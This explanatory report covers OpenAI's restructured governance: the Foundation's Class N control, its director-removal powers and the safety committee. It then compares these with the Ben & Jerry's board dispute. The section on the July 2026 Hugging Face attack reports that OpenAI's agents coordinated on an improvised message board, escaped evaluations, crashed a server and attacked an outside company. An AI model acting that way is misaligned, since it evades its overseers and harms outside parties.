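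The Foundation can appoint all the Group's directors, despite having only a 26 per cent stake, because it alone holds Class N, a special class of stock that carries that right. Class N also has consent rights, listed in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors, or to change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms Class N, including through a merger. These rights block most of the ways investors might otherwise try to get around Class N.

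### Other stockholders can remove directors too

California's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) makes the same distinction. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, however, reported that the Foundation had the sole power to do both, and OpenAI says that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time" without mentioning that anyone else can remove them.

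The Group's charter explains the difference in wording. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and legal advocates who had campaigned against the original plan, says that stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

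This gives investors more power than Delaware's default rule, under which only the Foundation, as the holder of Class N, could remove these directors without cause. The statute does not expressly let a charter extend that vote to investors, so a director they removed without cause might ask the Court of Chancery to declare the removal invalid.

Suppose every share has one vote and holdings have not changed since the restructuring. The stockholders other than the Foundation then have 74 per cent of the votes, more than the two-thirds they need. They cannot succeed without Microsoft, because employees and other investors have only 47 per cent. Even with Microsoft's 27 per cent, they need about 84 per cent of the votes of employees and other investors. The Foundation can block the removal if holders of another 7.4 per cent side with it.

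If the board has nine directors, investors can vote out three in a year, but the Foundation would presumably choose the replacements. Although the default rule lets the remaining directors fill vacancies, California's memorandum reserves appointments to the Foundation. The memorandum does not bar the Foundation from reappointing someone investors have removed, though the charter might.

Not For Private Gain objects that investors could use this power against directors they consider too devoted to the mission. Investors might not have to use it, since a director who wants to stay has a reason not to antagonise Microsoft. But the statement accepts that the one-third limit prevents gross abuse, and that a vote of the Foundation's board is much easier to organise than a vote of stockholders.

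Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" because investors have no way to end their power. This is correct for the Foundation's board, on which no stockholder has a vote. Investors can remove the same people only from the Group's board. If they removed Bret Taylor from it, for example, he would still chair the Foundation's board and help choose his replacement there.

### What happens if the Foundation gives up Class N

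Only the Foundation can appoint directors while it holds its Class N stock, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock. If the board did so, holders of the other voting stock would presumably elect the directors. The memorandum appears to treat Class B as stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation would then be one large stockholder among several, with about the same voting power as Microsoft.

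The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission, a charter amendment that ends the sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces Class N's rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Giving up the stock is not on this list. A cautious board would treat a surrender of the stock as a change of control and give notice, but a board that wanted to avoid a dispute could argue that it had only disposed of the Foundation's own property and had not consented to any change by the company.

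According to Delaware's news release, its attorney general will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would surely include a surrender. However, a later review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026), summarises the formal Delaware statement as having the same list as California's, except for the move of headquarters.

The omission could also affect later notices. Once Class N was gone, the Group could change its mission without the Foundation's approval. The Foundation would then have nothing to consent to, so it might not have to notify California of the change.

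Receiving notice does not give the state a veto either. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days start only once the notice contains all the required information. But the state would probably have to sue to stop a change that the Foundation's board still wanted. Under the memorandum, disputes over its terms go to the San Francisco Superior Court.

The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they could hardly justify giving up control for nothing, but an offer of payment would be harder to judge. If investors offered the Foundation another $50 billion of stock in exchange for Class N, its directors could say that the money would fund medical research and so benefit humanity. The attorney general would then have to argue that control of an AI developer was worth more to the mission than the research.

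### Counting the directors on both boards

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also joined the Group's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced he was joining the Foundation's board.

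The table assumes that no director left in the meantime and that Christiano sits only on the Foundation's board. The last two columns assume that every Foundation director attends and that a majority of those present decides, which is Delaware's default rule.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the Group's board | Only on the Foundation's board | Votes needed to remove a Group director | Of these, votes needed from people on both boards |
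|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| If one more director left the Group's board | 11 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The July appointments made it harder to assemble an independent majority. Christiano's appointment only restored the position of the previous October, when removing a director likewise required four votes from people who sat on both boards. Four of the nine shared directors would have to leave the Group's board for Foundation-only directors to hold a majority of the Foundation's eleven seats.

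OpenAI's agreements with the states require much less than that. California's memorandum required "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the chair of its safety committee, to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring (by 28 October 2026). Delaware's news release describes the commitment as at least two Foundation-only directors, including the safety committee's chair. Christiano and Kolter satisfy Delaware's version but may not satisfy California's. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the original seven shared directors had to leave the Group's board. OpenAI's own description supports that reading, because it says a second director will "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board.

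OpenAI says it gave the two boards nearly the same members to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success moving together. The events of 2023 give this some support, because the directors who dismissed Altman complained that they lacked reliable information about the company. Someone who attends the Group's board meetings should know more about its plans than an outsider who reads reports about them.

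The drawback is that the same people have to act in both roles. On most questions a Group director must balance profit against the mission and other people's interests, while a Foundation director must serve the mission. At a Group meeting, nine people may approve a product that will earn billions but slightly weakens the Foundation's influence, because they consider it a fair balance. At their next meeting, as Foundation directors, they have to ask whether the directors who approved it should keep their seats. The states require them to take annual training on their separate duties, taught by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help them notice a conflict, but they still have to judge their own decisions.

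### A vote against a colleague

Suppose Kolter and Christiano conclude in late 2026 that one of the Group's directors has repeatedly ignored safety warnings. That director also sits on the Foundation's board and votes against removal. Kolter and Christiano then need votes from four of the other eight directors who sit on both boards. If they get them, the Foundation, as the only holder of Class N shares, can remove the director and name a replacement the same day by written consent.

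The eight have reasons to hesitate. They may have voted for the decisions that Kolter and Christiano now criticise, in which case removing a colleague would imply that they had failed too. Altman is one of the eight unless he is the target, and the Group's directors oversee his work as chief executive. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are important OpenAI customers. Only two of the eleven voters would be judging a board they don't sit on, though none of this proves that the eight would vote wrongly.

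If the whole Group board were at fault, asking the conflicted directors to stand aside would not solve the problem. If all nine conflicted directors left the meeting, the remaining two would be too few for the default quorum of six. If the nine stayed and abstained, the other two would be four votes short, because the default rule requires a majority of everyone present. The Foundation could avoid this by giving a committee of Foundation-only directors the power to remove Group directors, but a majority of the full board would have to create that committee before the dispute began.

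Kolter and Christiano might also risk their own seats by dissenting. If the Foundation follows the default for a self-appointing nonprofit, six of its eleven directors can remove any of the others without giving a reason. The nine shared directors could therefore remove both of them. In 2023 four of the six directors used the same kind of power to remove Altman.

Dismissing the chief executive now takes more votes than it did then. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes court documents from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors must agree to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the Group has eight non-employee directors, six must vote for dismissal, so any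 three can block it.

The new rule would not necessarily have saved Altman in 2023, when all three of the board's non-employee members voted to dismiss him. The Foundation could also get around the rule by using its right to remove the Group's directors. Suppose the eight non-employee directors are split four to four on dismissing Altman. Those in favour are two votes short on the Group's board, but on the Foundation's board, with Kolter and Christiano, they have six of the eleven votes. They could replace two of Altman's supporters on the Group's board with people who agreed with them, and the new board could then dismiss him by six votes to two. Used this way, the removal right gives the Foundation-only directors real influence, but only when the shared directors are already divided.

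### Stopping a release without removing anyone

The states obtained two other controls, which may matter more because they don't depend on removing a director. One is in OpenAI Group's charter, which requires the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, on safety and security issues. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty.

In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that a standard public benefit corporation would no longer have to put the mission first. The final agreement addresses that concern for safety and security but not for other subjects. For example, a decision to lobby against an AI law might fall under the ordinary balancing duty, even if the law would have made the technology safer.

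The other control is the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety practices in the development and release of models throughout OpenAI. It can require the Group to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own safety thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the Group was to give the committee an effective right of approval. The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board but can observe all its meetings. Kolter has chaired the committee since the restructuring, and Christiano has joined it.

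Halting a release has several advantages over removing a director. The committee does not have to declare a colleague unfit to serve, find a replacement, or persuade investors that the company will survive. It can also lift the halt if it turns out to be wrong. A halt stops the release directly, whereas removing a director leaves a bad decision in place until the new board reverses it.

The committee has used this authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two model delays and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain regards his evidence as encouraging. But it is hard to evaluate because he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the company changed. A company may also accept a short delay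 more readily than a halt that makes it give up a product.

Outsiders do not know exactly how far the committee's power extends. The states' agreements do not define "safety and security". By September 2026, OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to that authority. The memorandum has no similar requirement for changes to the committee's members, so a majority of the Foundation's board might be able to weaken the committee by replacing them.

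The committee also needs people to check what the company tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the Group. The Foundation cannot easily blame the company for this, because the memorandum requires the Group to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about how much is necessary, the Foundation's board decides. But borrowed staff would still be employees of the company under review, so the committee might do better to hire some of its own.

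### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how early these controls can take effect. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, and a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

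Not For Private Gain, which gives this chronology, left open whether the Safety and Security Committee had played any part in these decisions or had been told about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

Formally, the committee's authority covers model development, so it could have demanded that the tests stop. But its best-defined power is over releases, and the agents did their damage before OpenAI had released the models. The committee may also have had no warning. Kolter is entitled to the information that the Group's board regularly receives and to anything else on safety that the company shares with that board. If managers did not tell the Group's directors about the message board, he would not have learned of it through this right either.

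The power to remove directors would have been even less use in July, because nobody can replace a board quickly enough to interrupt a weekend attack. It becomes useful later, if an investigation finds that directors ignored warnings or failed to ask for information. The Foundation would then have to decide whether to remove people who held nine of the eleven seats on its own board.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation of Astra, a then unreleased model with powerful cyber abilities, and promised new safeguards. Not For Private Gain describes this as the company's decision and does not credit the committee. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. It presumably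 approved this one or chose not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

The committee also had little written policy to apply to Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model is safe to release, did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities. OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as critical in cyber operations without having updated the framework. The committee could still have halted the release, but it would have had to decide for itself what counted as safe enough.

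Christiano joined the board within days of the release. He helped develop a method of training language models with human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

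His arrival gives the committee technical knowledge and a second member who owes no duties to the Group's stockholders. It is also mild evidence that the Foundation's directors will accept a colleague who disagrees with them, but not evidence of how they would vote if he asked them to remove someone.

### Do the powers restrain the company or protect its directors?

Critics of the restructuring disagree about how much of the nonprofit's control the states preserved. Before the deal closed, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the attorneys general that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit in control only formally. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. On this view, better voting rights help little if the people who hold them run the nonprofit for the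 company's benefit.

Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain takes a more favourable view. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, he considers the nonprofit's loss of exclusive control over artificial general intelligence serious, but thinks the states won major concessions on safety and oversight. Much of his disagreement with Public Citizen comes from what each compares the deal with. Public Citizen compares it with a nonprofit that actually controls its business, while Whitmer compares it with OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit to make grants and let others choose the company's directors.

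The attorneys general present the result as a success. Delaware's Kathy Jennings said the agreement required "primacy for safety and security", and OpenAI claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The attorneys general and OpenAI negotiated the deal, so they have an interest in defending it. Their claims about the Foundation's formal powers are largely correct, but those powers are not evidence of how willing its directors are to use them.

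Not For Private Gain tried to measure this by reviewing 20 commitments in the agreements. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more. It judged three "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement that most of the Group's directors be independent. It rated one partially compliant and one uncertain. It left the other two open because the deadlines for a second Foundation-only director and a first annual public report had not arrived.

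Campaigners made these ratings, and many rest on missing information rather than proven failures. For instance, they presume compliance with the requirement for regular meetings with California's attorney general, because the content and frequency of those meetings are not public. Even so, they credit OpenAI where the evidence supports it. For example, they rate the Foundation's control through Class N as compliant, though they question how the directors use it.

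Some of the best evidence for those doubts comes from Taylor, who chairs both boards. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research, he said the public benefit corporation did the research and ensured safety, while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That is a fair description of who does the daily work, but it is worrying as an account of the nonprofit's role, because the states left the Foundation with the power to overrule the company on safety.

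Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint and remove the company's directors would chiefly entrench them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. That would keep Microsoft from installing a board that wanted higher profits, but it would also keep anyone from installing a more cautious one.

The evidence does not settle whether this has happened. Two formal delays and Christiano's appointment suggest it has not, while the lack of oversight staff, the choice of two customers' chief executives for both boards and Taylor's description of the nonprofit suggest it has. The directors' financial incentives are also mixed. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in the Group, so profits help to pay for its charitable work, and its warrant is worth more if the share price rises quickly. A director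 who wants to fund medical research could therefore be reluctant to delay a profitable model.

In principle, the attorneys general could act if the Foundation's directors failed to remove people who were undermining the mission, because that failure might breach their duties to the charity. They would have to distinguish neglect from an honest decision to keep a director. Required meetings may help, since they let California's attorney general question the Foundation's directors twice a year and the Group's senior staff every quarter. Better information makes a lawsuit easier to prepare, but the Foundation's board still decides first whether to remove a director.

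### Before OpenAI sells shares to the public

OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right depends on Class N shares, not on its percentage of the company. If new shares made up 10 per cent of the company after the sale, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 to 23.4 per cent, and it would need slightly more votes from other stockholders to block investors who wanted to remove a director. But if the charter counts all shares, not just those voted, small stockholders who do not vote would make the two-thirds needed for removal harder to reach.

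The greater risk is that investment banks or large buyers will ask OpenAI to weaken Class N before the sale. Such terms can change late, as when Anthropic added its founders' special share between drafts of its prospectus. At OpenAI, an amendment that particularly harmed Class N would need the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to one that materially reduced its rights. The sale might also need the Foundation's approval if the new shares carried a vote on directors.

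In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported no known amendments to the Group's charter since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that Class N's powers and the Safety and Security Committee's contract would survive a listing. It also called for the Foundation to publish any approval it gave for changes connected with the sale, which would let outsiders see what the Foundation had received in return.

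The Foundation has more bargaining power before a listing than it is likely to have afterwards. It could withhold its approval until the Group paid for safety staff, published the committee's contract or moved more directors off the shared board. But unless the boards change first, the same nine people would negotiate for both sides. They would propose the terms as directors of the Group and approve them as directors of the Foundation, where approval needs six votes.

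## Whether an owner can remove an independent mission board: Ben & Jerry's

The OpenAI Foundation owns the stock that elects OpenAI Group's directors. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, had no such stock and relied on a contract in which the owner of all the shares promised not to remove them. In December 2025 the owner changed the rules on who could serve, and by late January every independent director was off the board. The directors say this broke the promise, while the owner says it only updated the company's governance. A federal court in New York has not yet decided the dispute.

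### What Unilever promised in 2000

On 12 April 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever announced that the Ben & Jerry's board had approved its $326 million offer (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, said they would have preferred to stay independent (Food Online, 2000). In a joint court brief, the directors and the company's charitable foundation say that Unilever won the bidding by accepting an independent board with no end date (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). They quote Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

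Cohen (2022) gave a court a copy of the merger agreement in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*. The agreement created a board of eleven directors with one-year terms and no limit on the number of terms.

| Directors | Seats | Who chose them | Who could end their term early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I (independent) | 7 | The Class I directors in office | A majority of the Class I directors |
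| Class M | 2 | At first an outside company, Meadowbrook Lane; later the Class M directors in office | A majority of the Class M directors |
| Class U | 1 | Unilever's subsidiary Conopco | Conopco |
| Chief executive | 1 | Conopco, after consulting a committee of directors | Conopco, by ending their employment |

Conopco would own all the shares and so cast every vote. It promised to elect whomever each class nominated, to remove a director if a majority of that director's class asked in writing, and otherwise to leave the Class I and Class M directors in place. When all seven Class I seats were filled, Conopco could remove a Class I director only if four of the seven asked in writing. The promise resembled a venture capital voting agreement, except that a single stockholder held all the votes and had agreed to cast most of them as directed by people who had no votes themselves.

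The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. A majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if it reasonably judged the step inconsistent with the brand's essential character.

The owner kept control of finance, operations and everything else that the agreement did not assign to the board. It could appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but had to consult the committee in good faith first. If the owner and the board could not agree on the annual business plan, the owner decided. The company had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, and the board divided the money between the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and other causes. After ten years, the contributions could stop if Unilever reasonably found the foundation's work unacceptable.

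The agreement gave the directors' seats better legal protection than their authority over the mission. Any director could enforce the ban on removal, and a nominee whom the owner refused to seat could enforce the rules on appointments. Two named directors, Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, could jointly enforce terms on matters such as staff numbers, operations in Vermont, living wages and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses. Their right was narrower than Food Online reported when it said that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. Only the parties to the agreement could enforce the board's authority over the mission or the duty to consult about the chief executive, and one of those parties, Ben & Jerry's, was about to become the other's subsidiary.

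### From the West Bank to a new chief executive

The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public fight. The directors say that in that time they kept a Vermont plant from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones.

In 2021 the board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, and announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors say Unilever supported them at first, but the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter say it objected, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, and several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. The boycotts probably do not explain the whole fall, since Ben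 & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever.

Unilever got around the decision in 2022 by selling the licensee the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories, without the board's consent. The directors sued that July and settled in December, so no court gave a final ruling on whether their power over the trademark covered such a sale. The sale stood, and in return Unilever agreed to respect the board's responsibility for the mission and to pay $5 million to groups chosen by its chair, Anuradha Mittal. In an amendment, Unilever also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to a company that works with Palestinian farmers.

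The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that in December 2023 Unilever blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members if they published it. They later added a complaint about a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to the brief, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, stopped the post because it mentioned Trump. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

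On 3 March 2025 Unilever told the board that it intended to replace the chief executive, David Stever, within days. Stever had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. The directors say Unilever gave them four days to respond, before they had formed the committee it had to consult. They also allege that ter Kulve had told Stever in February 2024 to fix his board, adding, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change."

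Unilever's side replied that it had tried to consult the directors and they had refused to engage. It also said that Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Both accounts of his departure could be true if he resigned after learning that Unilever meant to replace him. Even if the directors are right about the process, the agreement entitled them only to be consulted, so Unilever could still have chosen someone else.

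In 2025 Unilever also ordered its first audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in 24 years and withheld most of a payment due that May. It had given the foundation more than $68 million over those 24 years. The directors claim that the audit found no wrongdoing, and that Unilever then threatened to withhold future funding unless Mittal left the foundation's board. Greenfield resigned from the company on 17 September 2025, saying that the independence Unilever had guaranteed was gone, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026).

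### Three days of new rules

On 6 December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, led by ter Kulve. Unilever kept 19.9 per cent of the company, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The merger agreement binds successors, and Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's unusual governance.

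The directors say Magnum adopted new eligibility rules between 12 and 15 December. The rules limited directors to nine years, counting years already served, and required them to sign a new code of conduct. The directors say the code would have given Magnum control of their personal phones, though the clause they quote covers only devices "used for" Magnum's business.

The term limit disqualified Mittal at once and allowed two colleagues, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, to stay until the end of the year. By 23 January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Three of them had exceeded the limit, and the other three faced the demand to sign the code. The two remaining members had links to Magnum and Unilever.

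The date of Mittal's departure is disputed. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *BJF Letter Motion Requesting Intervention* (2025) still described her as the board's chair on 18 December, and her lawyer still called her that in September 2026. Some press reports say she stepped down in 2026.

The independent directors had also nominated Chris Miller, who had worked at the company for seventeen years and once ran its social mission. They say Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", then declared it invalid days later under bylaws that Magnum had adopted after the appointment and backdated. Magnum says he was never properly appointed. The directors say Magnum also changed the quorum so that the board could meet without any of them.

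Disqualifying all the independent directors, rather than just one, left Magnum room to claim the right to choose their replacements. Under the merger agreement, the Class I directors in office choose candidates for Class I seats, so if one leaves, the others pick the replacement. The agreement does not say who chooses if none are left. Its drafters had considered this problem for the interim directors who served until the merger closed. If all of those had left, the other directors would have had to appoint three outsiders.

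In a court filing that January, the former directors challenged Magnum's plan to appoint successors (Marrow, 2026, *Former Ben & Jerry’s directors challenge Magnum efforts to shape independent board*). Ben & Jerry's nevertheless named three new directors on 26 August and indicated that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*) that the company had added the three improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement". According to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*, the board had five members by late October. These were presumably the three new directors and the two who had stayed.

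### Is disqualifying a director the same as removing one?

The directors argue that the agreement lets the owner remove an independent director only when a majority of the independent directors asks in writing, and that nobody asked. They say the agreement makes no exception for new eligibility rules, and they cite an 1879 New York case for the principle that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right it has granted by contract.

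The wording of the agreement also supports them. It bars any "Ineligible Director" from election, but defines the term to cover only people who were on the board when the parties signed. Such a person became ineligible by refusing to sell their shares to Unilever, publicly disparaging Unilever or the deal, or trying to stop it. The drafters therefore knew how to disqualify a director, but did not extend the rule to anyone who joined later. The ban on removal would also give directors no protection if the owner could add new grounds for disqualification whenever it liked.

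By the directors' account, Magnum argues that it amended the bylaws lawfully, that the new rules mostly put existing requirements in writing, and that the directors gave up their objection by accepting earlier changes in 2022. The directors reply that the 2022 changes included no term limits. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever calls the outcome a lawful application of governance rules. Magnum told VermontBiz that it was building a "refreshed" board with an independent leader and an independent majority (*Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*).

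The agreement obliges the owner to elect the candidates the directors choose, and Mittal's disqualification took effect immediately. These facts weaken another argument the owner could make, that a term limit only restricts who may stand at the next annual election and doesn't remove anyone.

Magnum has a better argument about the code of conduct. The merger agreement requires every director to follow Unilever's code without specifying a version, and a code written in 2000 would need updating. The directors answer that they had to follow only the 2000 version, which they signed again as part of the 2022 settlement. They add that even a director who breaks the code stays on the board until a majority of the independent directors asks for that director's removal.

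Any owner would find that last point hard to accept if a chair had behaved badly. In counterclaims filed on 4 September 2026, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct and of choosing friends for the board over independent candidates. News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* reports that Magnum also accused her of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the allegations a pressure tactic and said that Unilever executives had once dismissed them as slander. Mittal is suing for defamation, and on 28 October a federal judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss her claims and was inclined to move the case to New York, according to *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026).

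No court has ruled on the accusations against Mittal. If they are true, the contract had a serious flaw, because the owner could remove her as chair only by persuading directors she had helped choose. The directors say Unilever should have agreed with them on an independent investigator and let them vote on the evidence. Misconduct by Mittal would not justify the nine-year limit, which also ended the service of directors nobody had accused.

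### What the court has decided

On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He held that under the agreement's plain meaning, neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors had warned that under this reading, only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could sue Unilever in Ben & Jerry's name. They also say Unilever accepted the chief executive's right to sue only after replacing Stever.

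Castel held that these plaintiffs could not bring the claims. He did not hold that Unilever was entitled to block the statements, but the result is much the same for a board that wanted to publish one.

Some claims about payments and control of the board continue. The main dispute has probably survived because a clause lets individual directors enforce the ban on removal. Magnum was still contesting the allegation of wrongful removal in September.

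| What the owner did | What the directors could invoke | Position by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the rights in Israel and the territories | A veto over some uses of the trademark | Settled in 2022; the sale stood |
| Blocked public statements | Primary responsibility for the mission | Claims dismissed because the directors could not sue for the company |
| Replaced the chief executive | A right to be consulted | Apparently dismissed for the same reason |
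| Withheld money from the foundation | A right to divide the annual contributions | Unclear; some claims about payments continue |
| Separated the business from Unilever | No veto | No court stopped it |
| Imposed a term limit and a new code | The ban on removal | Undecided |
| Refused to seat Miller and named three others | The right to choose candidates | Undecided; no court has stopped the appointments |

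An owner that cannot remove a mission board can still do a great deal to weaken it. Unilever first used the powers it had clearly kept, over the chief executive and the money. A chief executive who owes the job to the owner is less likely to carry out the board's wishes, and a foundation short of funds is less able to support the board. The change in eligibility then emptied the seats, which gave Magnum an opening to choose the next directors. Only these later steps clearly raise a question under the ban on removal.

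Delay has also helped the owner. More than ten months after the new rules at Ben & Jerry's, no court had decided who belonged on the board, whereas the Gabb Wireless dispute over a single board seat reached trial in under three months. If the former directors win, they will return to a company with a different chief executive and perhaps a different foundation.

### How far the comparison with OpenAI goes

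Fried and Reiter use the phrase "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that mission guardians will hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what the guardians wanted. With the Israeli licence, for example, the directors tried to stop sales in the territories, and the licensee ended up with a permanent right to sell there. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

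According to Gioino, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever given guardians this kind of power over investors. That count must exclude companies such as Novo Nordisk, whose foundation can outvote other investors. Three cases are too few to show how often such guardians fail.

Fried told Gioino that the Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they wanted and "couldn't easily be removed". That fairly described the contract and Unilever's difficulties in 2021. It fits later events less well, because Magnum emptied the independent seats within about seven weeks of becoming the owner. If the courts accept what Magnum did, the contract was riskier for the mission than for investors.

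The directors of Ben & Jerry's were also in a much weaker legal position than a foundation or trust that holds director-electing stock. Suppose the funds in the seven-seat company copied Magnum and used their 900 votes to adopt a bylaw with a nine-year limit that disqualified one of the trust's four directors. Delaware law lets bylaws set qualifications for directors, but a court might strike this one down, as the Court of Chancery did in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* with a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Even if the limit survived, the trust could elect someone else to the seat. The Ben & Jerry's directors could nominate successors only while they held office, so they lost that power when they lost their seats.

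A trust could also sue more easily, because as a stockholder it could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly held each seat without having to claim that it spoke for the company. A careful charter would also require the trust's consent to any new qualification for the directors it appoints. OpenAI's Foundation already has a consent right over bylaws that particularly harm its special stock, which would probably cover a rule aimed at its appointees.

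The guardians' powers differ too. Unilever's most useful powers were choosing the chief executive and setting the budget. At OpenAI, a board that the Foundation appoints holds those powers, so no outside investor can simply install a new chief executive to work around the guardians. The pressure on OpenAI's directors in 2023 came from staff and Microsoft instead.

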